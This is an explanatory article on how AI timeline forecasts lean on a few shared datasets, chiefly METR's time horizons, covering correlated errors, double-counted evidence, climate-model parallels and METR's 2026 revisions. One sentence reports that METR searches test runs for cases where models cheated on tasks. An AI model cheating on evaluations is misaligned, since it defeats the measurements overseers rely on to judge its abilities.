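# How AI timeline forecasts depend on a few shared datasets

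## What AI timeline forecasts are and where their data come from

An AI timeline forecast is a dated prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated capability. The capability can be fairly narrow, such as doing all the programming at an AI company, or as broad as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do nearly everything people do with their minds. Most serious forecasters give a probability distribution rather than a single year. They state a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, and an interval around it that can span decades. Many forecasts take their numbers from the same few datasets, chiefly those of two research organisations, METR and Epoch AI, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

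### Four kinds of forecast

A scenario is a forecast written as a story with dates. The best known is AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group in Berkeley. It runs from 2025 through 2027. In the story's final year, AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at virtually every mental task. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that progress on its quantitative measures was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026.

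A quantitative model uses equations instead of a story. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains the same group's AI Futures Model, which predicts, among other things, when two kinds of AI will arrive. An Automated Coder (AC) could replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) could do all of the company's AI research and development. Each forecaster enters values for the uncertain quantities, and the program runs many simulations with values spread around them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, moved the model's estimates back by a year and arrived at medians of 2030 for the AC and 2031 for the SAR. Those dates are now outdated, because in November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that the SAR would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

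On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, many people answer the same question. Metaculus users enter probabilities or date ranges, which the site combines into a community forecast. Each question specifies what counts as the event and which publication will be used to settle it (the resolution source). The AI Futures Project cites an aggregate of forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction-market site Manifold that, at the end of 2025, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

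An expert survey questions selected people rather than anyone who wants to take part. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a standing panel of AI specialists and other forecasters to track how their opinions change. Survey results depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project also cites, the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

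The four kinds of forecast overlap. The AI Futures Project published a quantitative model alongside its scenario, with estimates from professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch. A METR researcher has released a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, according to METR's February progress report (METR, 2026). Metaculus users and survey panellists can read all of this before they answer.

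### METR and Epoch AI

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a Berkeley nonprofit of about 30 people, founded in 2023. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR is funded mainly by private philanthropies, that the major AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash, and that the AI Futures Project works one floor above it.

METR's best-known product is a chart of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded 50% horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). These figures measure task difficulty, not how long the AI works. When an AI succeeds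 at a task, it typically finishes several times faster than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour 50% horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

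The doubling time is how long the best time horizon takes to double. A 2-hour horizon grows to 16 hours in a year if the doubling time is four months, or to about six and a half hours if it is seven months.

METR does not follow a fixed schedule. According to its log, it added new models fifteen times between March 2025 and May 2026, sometimes on consecutive days and once after a gap of more than two months. It warns that it may skip some releases. In November 2026 it published a new round of results, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version of the chart includes tasks that are far longer than the old ones, and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

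Anyone can download METR's raw data and analysis code, which is a large part of why its numbers are so widely used. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the whole trend to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Like any analysis based on the public files, this check could not test for one possible bias, that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to test it.

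Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data from across the AI industry, including how much computing went into each notable model, how large the data centres are, how much the companies earn, and how models score on a range of benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). It updates these databases as new models and figures appear, and others may download the tables and reuse them with credit. Epoch also makes its own forecasts. The AI Futures Project interprets Epoch's GATE model, at median settings, as forecasting AGI in 2034.

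Forecasters use three measures in particular from this kind of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 60 days, perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If today's methods need a tenth of the compute that the reference year's methods needed for the same result, that training run counts as 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, which Epoch estimates from results on many benchmarks so that models with few tests in common can be compared. Its units are arbitrary, and only differences between scores are meaningful. If the leading score rises 15 points a year, a model five points behind the leader is about four months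 behind.

### The parts of a forecast

Any dated forecast has to contain a measure of what AI can do now, a rate at which that measure changes, a threshold on it that stands for the milestone, and a rule for projecting from the current level to the threshold. A survey respondent may work all this out mentally without writing it down, but *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement to AI 2027, lays it out explicitly. Its milestone was a "superhuman coder", which is similar to the AC but somewhat more demanding. The simpler of its two models needed the following inputs.

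| Part | Value in Lifland and Jurkovic | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Present capability | 80% time horizon of 15 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | METR's data |
| Rate of change | Horizon doubles every 4.5 months (80% interval: 2.5 to 9) | Judgement, weighing several trends in METR's report |
| Threshold | Lifland: a 10-year horizon. Jurkovic: 1.5 months | Judgement |
| Rule | Doublings that keep their length (45–50% likely), shorten (40–45%) or lengthen (10%) | Mostly judgement |

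Datasets tend to supply a forecast's starting point and speed of progress, while people supply the threshold and the shape of the curve. The question writer sets the threshold on a forecasting platform, the questionnaire sets it in a survey, and respondents supply the rest.

The choice of threshold alone can move the forecast by more than two years. At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months is about 250 hours, which is a thousand times the starting horizon, or ten doublings. Lifland's threshold of ten years is 20,000 hours, or a little over sixteen doublings. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months from March 2025, it passes Jurkovic's threshold around the end of 2028 and Lifland's in the spring of 2031.

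The two authors represented an accelerating trend by making each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. On that assumption, the total waiting time is 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) months, which never exceeds 45 months however high the threshold. The dates move to August 2027 and the spring of 2028. (The real model also allowed for cost and speed, unreleased systems and AI's help with research, so these are not its published results.) The earliest and latest of these dates are more than three and a half years apart, although they all use the same METR data.

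### Why there are so few sources

Long tasks with measured human completion times are expensive to produce. METR hires professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. If three people try a one-hour task, METR pays for three hours of skilled work. For a task of one working month, it would pay for about 500 hours, and some of the attempts would fail. Even after METR greatly extended its task suite in January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, up from 14 of 170 (METR, 2026). Testing each new model also takes at least one to two weeks, because METR runs it six times on every task and then searches for runs in which it cheated.

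Kokotajlo wrote at the end of 2025 that METR's costs grow exponentially with the length of its tasks, and he worried that METR would have more or less given up by 2027. The longer tasks of November 2026 suggest that it has not, though Kinniment and colleagues write in their paper's title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Data on training compute is hard to collect because developers know exactly how much their training runs used but mostly keep it secret. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, gave no figure. Outsiders have to keep estimating the compute for each new model, and few organisations do this. Developers also hold the best evidence on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it. Kokotajlo said in the December 2025 post that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift than time horizons if there were a regular series of good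 uplift studies.

Cost and secrecy account for the shortage, but they do not explain why so many people settled on one chart. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* offers a technical reason. AI models soon reach top marks on an ordinary benchmark, and researchers replace it with a harder one. The new scores are not comparable with the old, so the two sets cannot be combined to show a long-term trend. METR got around this by ranking tasks from different test sets by how long they take a person, from software chores of a few seconds to research problems of eight hours.

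The forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* offers a less flattering reason. Its writer argued that people who already believed in short timelines wanted an "outside view" to support them, meaning an argument from trends and track records that doesn't require a theory of how deep learning works. METR's plot had few points, but the writer thought the other outside views didn't help their case. Interest rates were well below what one might expect if investors saw AGI coming by 2030, people had been wrongly announcing AGI since the 1960s, and experts and experienced forecasters leaned towards 2050, depending on the question. One commenter replied that it was odd to trust the interest rate more than the plot, since it is a single data point affected by everything else in the economy. The AI 2027 team objected that they had almost finished their scenario before METR's report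 appeared, and one of them recalled that the chart had moved his forecast slightly later. In 2026 the writer added a note to the top of the post saying "It looks like I was wrong!"

The suspicion that forecasters choose a dataset because it fits what they already think still deserves some weight, because it affects how to count evidence. If it is right, a dataset's popularity is weak evidence of its quality, and its users might have agreed without it. The AI Futures Project's own account fits this suspicion only in part. In a December 2025 post, the group considered expert opinion, comparisons with the computing power of the brain, and company revenue before choosing METR's series as the best benchmark to extrapolate, and Kokotajlo admitted there to being "quite nervous" about relying on it so heavily. The group's overall view still gave some weight to the revenue method, which uses an Epoch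 dataset instead of METR's. In that dataset, the leading AI companies earn about $20 billion a year, and their revenue grows about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

Critics also describe this reliance on a few datasets. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks METR's tasks are too artificial to support much interpretation and worries that the graph became a bellwether anyway. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, adds that other famous charts of an approaching AI takeoff often rely on METR's concept and data too.

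Forecasts that agree may contain fewer separate pieces of evidence than there are forecasts. Suppose a modeller, the crowd on a forecasting platform and a survey panel all arrive at a median of 2029. If they had worked from unrelated observations, that would be three pieces of evidence. But if they all estimated the speed of progress from METR's chart, a mistake in how METR timed its human workers could push all three dates the same way, and their agreement would not reveal it. They would still amount to more than one piece of evidence, because each also made its own judgements about thresholds and the shape of the curve, and those judgements can differ by years.

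## How much several forecasts are worth when they share data

Averaging helps when forecasters make different mistakes. If one forecast is two years too early and another is two years too late, their average is right. If both are two years too early, so is the average, and adding more forecasts with the same error will not fix it. The value of several agreeing forecasts therefore depends on their error correlation, which measures how strongly two forecasts tend to miss in the same direction. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

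### The effective number of forecasts

Take n equally reliable forecasts. Each has an error with variance s² (the average squared miss), and every pair has the same error correlation r. When the n errors are added up, the variance of the total is n × s² from the forecasts themselves, plus r × s² for each of the n(n − 1) ways to match one forecast with another. Averaging divides the total by n, which divides its variance by n²:

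variance of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were unrelated, this would be s²/n. The correlated forecasts are therefore only as accurate as some smaller number of independent ones, which is the effective number of forecasts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. The last column of the table assumes that each forecast typically misses by three years.

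| Error correlation | 5 forecasts count as | 20 forecasts count as | Upper limit | Typical error of the average of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none | 1.3 years |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 | 1.8 years |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.3 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 2.7 years |

At a correlation of 0.5, fifteen more forecasts add almost nothing to the first five. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and found that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low" and that the value of each additional source can fall quickly. The subtitle of a 1991 article on their formula, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, still described the result as surprising.

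Each forecaster's error can be split into two parts, one that everybody shares, such as the effect of a flaw in a common dataset, and one that is the forecaster's own. Averaging n forecasts divides the variance of the individual part by n but does not reduce the shared part. The correlation r is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. If the shared data typically throws a date off by two years, and each person's own judgement throws it off by another two, each part has a variance of 4 and r is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5.

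A larger effective number does not always mean a more accurate average. If each person's own judgement were typically off by four years instead of two, r would fall to 0.2, and five forecasts would count as 2.8 instead of 1.7. But the typical error of their average would rise from 2.2 years to 2.7. The effective number only compares the group's average with a single member's forecast, which is easier to improve on when the members are erratic. Forecasters who use the same METR data but choose different thresholds probably have less correlated errors about the date than about the doubling time, but that doesn't make their dates more accurate.

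### Counting the same evidence twice

The same problem comes up when someone updates a probability. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that the best time horizon is doubling in less than five months. Then a report appears that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the odds by four to get 1 to 1, or 50%.

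A second report also favours the claim 4 to 1. If it comes from an independent measurement, the reader multiplies the odds by four again, which raises them from even to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if it restates the dataset behind the first report, the reader could have predicted its result without knowing whether the claim was true, so the factor is one and the probability stays at 50%.

Many real cases lie in between. *Combining Overlapping Information* shows how to update on experts whose opinions depend on each other in this way. If the second author used the same data but looked for mistakes and found none, a factor of 1.5 might be fair, which would bring the reader to 60%.

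If one dataset is clearly better than the rest, every forecaster should use it, and they may all be right. Those who avoided it to be independent would probably forecast worse. But readers are mistaken if they count the dataset three times because three forecasts use it.

A shared dataset can also be reliable for one purpose and less reliable for another. When ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's trend, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's completion times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings. At four months per doubling, that error would shift every forecast that starts from those horizons by about five months in the same direction.

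### Data, model structure and people

Forecasts that use different data can still depend on the same assumption. Two modellers might take their numbers from unrelated sources but both assume exponential growth. If progress slows down, both forecasts will be too early, even if their data are perfect. A second set of measurements protects against a flaw in METR's tasks or timings, but guarding against a wrong assumption about the shape of the curve requires a different kind of model.

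Forecasts may also depend on each other because the same person works on several of them, or on a forecast and the data behind it. According to Kinniment and colleagues, Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote the timelines supplement to AI 2027 with Lifland, also contributed to METR's November 2026 results. There is nothing improper about this, since few people know the subject well. But if he is mistaken about what makes a task hard for AI, the mistake could affect both the supplement and the results.

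Forecasters also read each other's forecasts. Giberson's *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* describes an experiment in which Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) told members of a crowd what the others had estimated. In later rounds the estimates moved closer together, but their average was no more accurate. An observer who saw only the final round would have taken the narrower range as a sign of greater certainty.

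The influence of one forecast on another can be hard to trace. Modellers usually cite their datasets, and a careful reader can find out which curve a model uses. It is much harder to tell whether a survey respondent who said 2030 would have said 2035 if they had not read AI 2027.

### Combining forecasters who know the same things

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Palley and Soll show that simple averages also give too much weight to the evidence all forecasters share, even if every forecaster handles the evidence perfectly. In their basic model, each forecaster sees one shared piece of evidence and also has private evidence.

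Suppose the shared evidence suggests that AI will reach some milestone in 2028. Each of five forecasters also has one private piece of evidence, just as reliable as the shared one, and the private pieces suggest 2034 on average. Each forecaster sensibly takes the midpoint between the shared evidence and their own, so the average of the five forecasts is 2031. Somebody who could see all six pieces of evidence would give each a sixth of the weight and forecast 2033. The average of the five forecasts gives the shared evidence half the weight because all five forecasters counted it.

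Palley and Soll's remedy, which they call pivoting, is to also ask each person to predict the average of the other respondents' answers. In this example, each forecaster knows that the others have seen the 2028 evidence but has to guess at their private evidence, and the best guess is the forecaster's own estimate. The predictions therefore average 2029.5, halfway between 2028 and 2031. From the gap between 2029.5 and 2031, we can work out that the shared evidence was 1.5 years below the average prediction, at 2028, and that the private evidence averaged 2034. Weighting the six pieces of evidence equally then gives 2033. Real people do not reason this neatly, but Palley and Soll tried the method in several studies and found that it can significantly outperform the simple average. Someone who has only the forecasts cannot make this correction.

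Shared information also affects the common advice to push a group's average probability closer to 0 or 1. Palley and Soll cite a 2014 article on this by Baron, Mellers and colleagues, *Two reasons to make aggregated probability forecasts more extreme*. The advice makes sense when people know different things. Suppose five forecasters start from even odds, and each finds separate evidence that favours a claim 4 to 1. Each says 80%, so the average is 80%. But someone with all the evidence would multiply the odds by four five times, reaching 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%, so the average is far too low.

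If all five forecasters had read the same report instead, 80% would already be the right answer, and raising it to 99.9% would add a great deal of confidence without any new evidence. The five forecasts look the same in both cases, so one has to find out what the forecasters read before making their average more extreme.

### What climate scientists measured

Climate science has gone further than most fields in measuring this kind of dependence. Research groups build computer models of the climate, and scientists often average the results. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, point out that these groups share literature, test data, ways of representing physical processes and even sections of code. Agreement among the models may therefore not mean a result is robust.

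Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, asked how many independent models a widely used set of 24 amounted to. For 35 quantities, including precipitation, cloudiness and wind, they mapped where each model's results differed from observations between 1979 and 1999, then measured how similar the error maps were. The 24 models would have counted as one if all the maps had been identical and as 24 if the maps had been unrelated.

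Their two methods gave answers of about 7.5 and 9 for the northern hemisphere after they removed the error pattern that the models had in common. When they left it in, one of the methods gave only three to four. The lower figure is the better comparison for AI timelines, where the main worry is a mistake that everyone makes. Even that figure may be too high, because the method uses squared correlations and so produces a larger number than the formula for averages. If every pair of models were equally correlated, a result of three to four would correspond to a correlation of about 0.5, and the 24 models would count as roughly two when averaged.

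Some of the models were obviously related, having been developed at the same centre or from the same code. Pennell and Reichler removed six of these and found that the effective number rose by less than 10%. The remaining models still had a lot in common, perhaps because people had designed them in similar ways. Removing the obvious duplicates from a list of AI forecasts may likewise leave most of the dependence in place.

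In *Climate Model Code Genealogy*, Kuma and colleagues (2023) traced the ancestry of climate model code directly and identified 12 main families. They examined 167 models, according to Eos, so weighting each model equally lets the larger families dominate. Models in the same family also often have similar climate properties.

Ignoring how climate models are related can noticeably change a forecast. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) compares two estimates of the chance that warming will exceed 2°C under a medium emissions scenario. The chance was 72% with 13 selected models and 85% with all 24 available models, several of which were variants of one another. The spread among models also most likely understates the real uncertainty, because the models are similar and share defects, according to *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction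 uncertainty* (2009).

Abramowitz and colleagues describe work showing that choosing climate models by past performance, without accounting for their dependence on one another, can produce a worse average than choosing them at random. They also argue that models should agree on whatever good observations have established, and that independence is valuable only where such observations are lacking. For AI timelines, this means independent opinions are useful on whether the tasks in METR's tests resemble real work and how far the trend will continue, but not on which of those tasks GPT-5 passed.

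Climate scientists can calculate these numbers because they have decades of observations to compare their models with. Too few AI timeline forecasts can be checked against outcomes yet for anyone to estimate r in the same way. The best available substitute is to trace each forecast's numbers to their sources.

### Three statements that AI progress doubles every four months

In 2026, three organisations said that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every four months: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models; the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group; and Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models. Because the three are such different organisations, their estimates might seem like independent evidence.

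AISI estimated that time horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. It fitted its own trend to METR's 80% time horizons for the leading models from OpenAI's o1-preview onward, according to a footnote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Including Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that AISI had left out of the main estimate, shortened the doubling time to four months.

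At the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives three reasons for the change, all based on METR's measurements: METR's revised data showed a faster trend than the old version, newly tested models had kept up the fast pace seen since 2024, and the group had further analyzed the existing data points.

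The third statement, "roughly every four months", is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, under the heading "Evidence from the outside world", and uses METR's measure, according to a footnote. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated the rate, but it gives three examples. A model from March 2024 could do four-minute tasks, one from a year later could do tasks of about an hour and a half, and one from a year after that could do 12-hour tasks. The first year's increase is about four and a half doublings, or one every 2.7 months, and the second year's is three, or one every four months, so the rate depends quite a lot on which models one includes.

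All three statements therefore rely on one series of measurements. Fithian (2026) reanalysed this series for 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that, among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes this easier range could exaggerate how fast AI is improving, and all three organisations would repeat the exaggeration.

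Their analyses were still partly separate. AISI used 80% horizons and chose its own starting model, Anthropic quoted the 50% measure and noted that the trend looks the same at 80%, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates differed by half a month. The agreement among these analyses is decent evidence that four months fairly summarizes METR's recent data, but it doesn't test the measurements themselves. The summary was worth checking because METR's first hint of a faster trend came from only six data points, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*.

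News coverage can make one dataset look like even more sources. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* attributes the 4.2-month figure to METR without mentioning that AISI did the fitting. A reader who saw this article and the three original statements might count four organisations in agreement.

The reader who began at 20% would reach 94% by treating the three statements as independent and multiplying the odds by four for each. Counting METR's data once gives 50%, or slightly more if the separate analyses add some evidence. AISI also measured a doubling time of 4.7 months on its own separate set of cybersecurity tasks, which can justify a probability above 50%.

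## METR's time-horizon measurements and their corrections

METR publishes one time horizon for each AI model it tests. Calculating it takes several steps, most of which involve a choice that METR could reasonably have made differently. METR revised its figures twice in early 2026. In January it introduced new tasks, which made recent progress look faster, and in March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the newest values by up to 20%.

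### From tasks to a time horizon

METR measures time horizons using a set of tasks. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228: 66 very short software tasks, 157 from a collection called HCAST, and five machine-learning research problems from a collection called RE-Bench. None takes a person more than 30 hours. The set is divided into 79 families of similar tasks. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, give "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical instructions. A program checks whether the result is right.

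METR then assigns each task a length, usually by having about four people attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in one hour and the other in four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. For the 29% of tasks without usable human times, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, discussed these conventions in a January 2026 note for METR. Using ordinary averages would have raised the task lengths by about 25%. Treating failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would also have raised them, while hiring top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have lowered them. Kwa thinks applying the same conventions throughout mattered most.

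Next, the AI model attempts every task, usually six to eight times. It succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task of length t. The numbers h and β differ from one AI model to another, and METR chooses the pair that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. If t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The steepness, β, determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For a success rate of 80%, (t/h)^β has to equal one quarter, which gives:

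80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1, and a sixteenth when β is 0.5.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two horizons imply a β slightly under 0.6. The resulting curve puts the model's chance of success at 71% on a one-hour task, 43% on an eight-hour task and 30% on a 20-hour task.

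METR derives the 50% and 80% horizons from the same two numbers, so they aren't fully separate measurements. Kwa points out that a model's 80% horizon can even fall when the model improves on the hardest tasks, because this flattens the whole curve. A trend in 80% horizons that matches the trend in 50% horizons is therefore only weak confirmation of it.

METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. It groups them into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

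METR uses a method called the bootstrap to estimate how much the result depends on the particular tasks. It draws task families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then does the same for the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task. It fits the curve again, repeats this many times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the horizons. For Opus 4.5, the first published range was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had "really no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

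In the last step, METR estimates the doubling time. It plots the horizons of models that were the best available when they came out against their release dates, using a logarithmic scale for the horizons, and fits a straight line, which represents a constant doubling time. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves in its March 2025 paper, but the exponential trend fitted much better, according to its page of current time horizons. METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the earlier steps don't force the points onto a line. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other parts of the method but accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding.

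### Version 1.1 and the faster trend

For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks to the original 170 (version 1.0), removed 15, and changed the description or human completion time of 53 others. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, and some let an AI pass easily by cheating. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source system from AISI.

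METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models for which it had version 1.0 results. On the new suite, the estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones. Those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, and Opus 4.5's by 11%, to 320 minutes. The new values generally lay within the ranges METR had already published, so no single change looked alarming, but together they made the trend line steeper.

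The tilt is visible from just two models, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out 29 months later. On the old suite, the horizon grew from 5.4 minutes to 138, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. On the new suite, it grew from 3.5 minutes to 214, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 4.9 months. METR's own trend lines, which include more models, show a similar change:

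| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (95% interval: 129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The identical figures in the first row are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It used their old values in both columns, and those early points strongly influence a line that starts in 2019.

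To check whether the new software, Inspect, had caused the changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. With Inspect, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9 minutes to 6, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. The software therefore didn't consistently raise the estimates for newer models, and METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

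METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it has no rigid rule for selecting them. In that case, the 165-day and 131-day figures measure slightly different things. METR considers the new suite better on the whole, and with good reason, since having more long tasks lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But a forecaster who switched from the old figure to the new one would have predicted an earlier date partly because METR had changed its tasks.

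*METR Time Horizons* presented the faster trend as the most important news in the release, and forecasters including the AI Futures Project adjusted their estimates to it. The forum writer expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizeable share of their computing budgets on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards.

### The correction of March 2026

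On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its program had been subtracting a penalty that grew with the square of β. Statisticians often use such penalties, a technique called regularisation, to keep a curve from following random noise too closely, but this one made every curve slightly flatter than the data warranted.

A curve that is too flat overstates the time horizons of strong models and understates those of weak ones. A strong model solves most of METR's tasks, so its curve falls to 50% among the longest tasks, where METR has little data. Flattening the curve moves that 50% point to even longer tasks. A weak model fails most of the tasks, so flattening its curve moves the 50% point to shorter ones.

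The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. It generally raised 80% horizons. METR had calculated the doubling times in the table above before it found the mistake, so the version 1.1 figures are probably a little too short. The two revisions of early 2026 thus changed the trend in opposite directions, and the change of tasks seems to have had the larger effect.

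### What else could change the results

Alexander Barry described the correction in a March 2026 note for METR, then looked for other choices that might matter as much. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes. It was the strongest model at the time, so it was the closest to the limit of METR's tasks and the most sensitive to assumptions.

Version 1.1 of METR's task suite has 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more. METR measured human completion times for only five of them and estimated the other 26. The old suite had 14 tasks of that length, six with measured times, so the new one has more than twice as many long tasks but one fewer measured time.

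Barry compared repeated attempts at the same tasks, and compared estimates with measured times where METR had both. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of his best guess at the true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. By his figures, averaging four successful attempts would narrow the range for attempts to a factor of about 1.6, but this doesn't help the estimates.

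Such errors tend to raise the measured horizon, because the tasks listed as longest are often ones whose lengths METR has overestimated. Suppose a task that takes six hours is listed as taking 16. A model that solves it gets credit for a 16-hour task, and its horizon goes up. Barry tried to estimate this effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, measuring how much Opus 4.6's horizon rose, and extrapolating back to lengths without any error. This reduced the horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. He thinks that accounting for the noise could lower it by 25–40% on average, which would mean that the published value is between a third and two thirds too high.

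That correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as he thought the data already contained, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. In a cruder check, he capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered the horizons of recent models by only 10–15%. Some of those horizons stayed above eight hours, so they can't be due only to a few tasks whose lengths were wildly overestimated.

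The shape of METR's curve can also give a better model a shorter 50% horizon. Under the logistic formula, a strong model is almost certain to complete very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail at them. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50% success at a longer task length. When Barry replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

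A handful of tasks can also have a large effect on a model's measured time horizon. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, and Barry recalculated the horizons without those 34. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of them, while Opus 4.6 always did. On two others, the success rate rose from 25% for Opus 4.5 to 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6.

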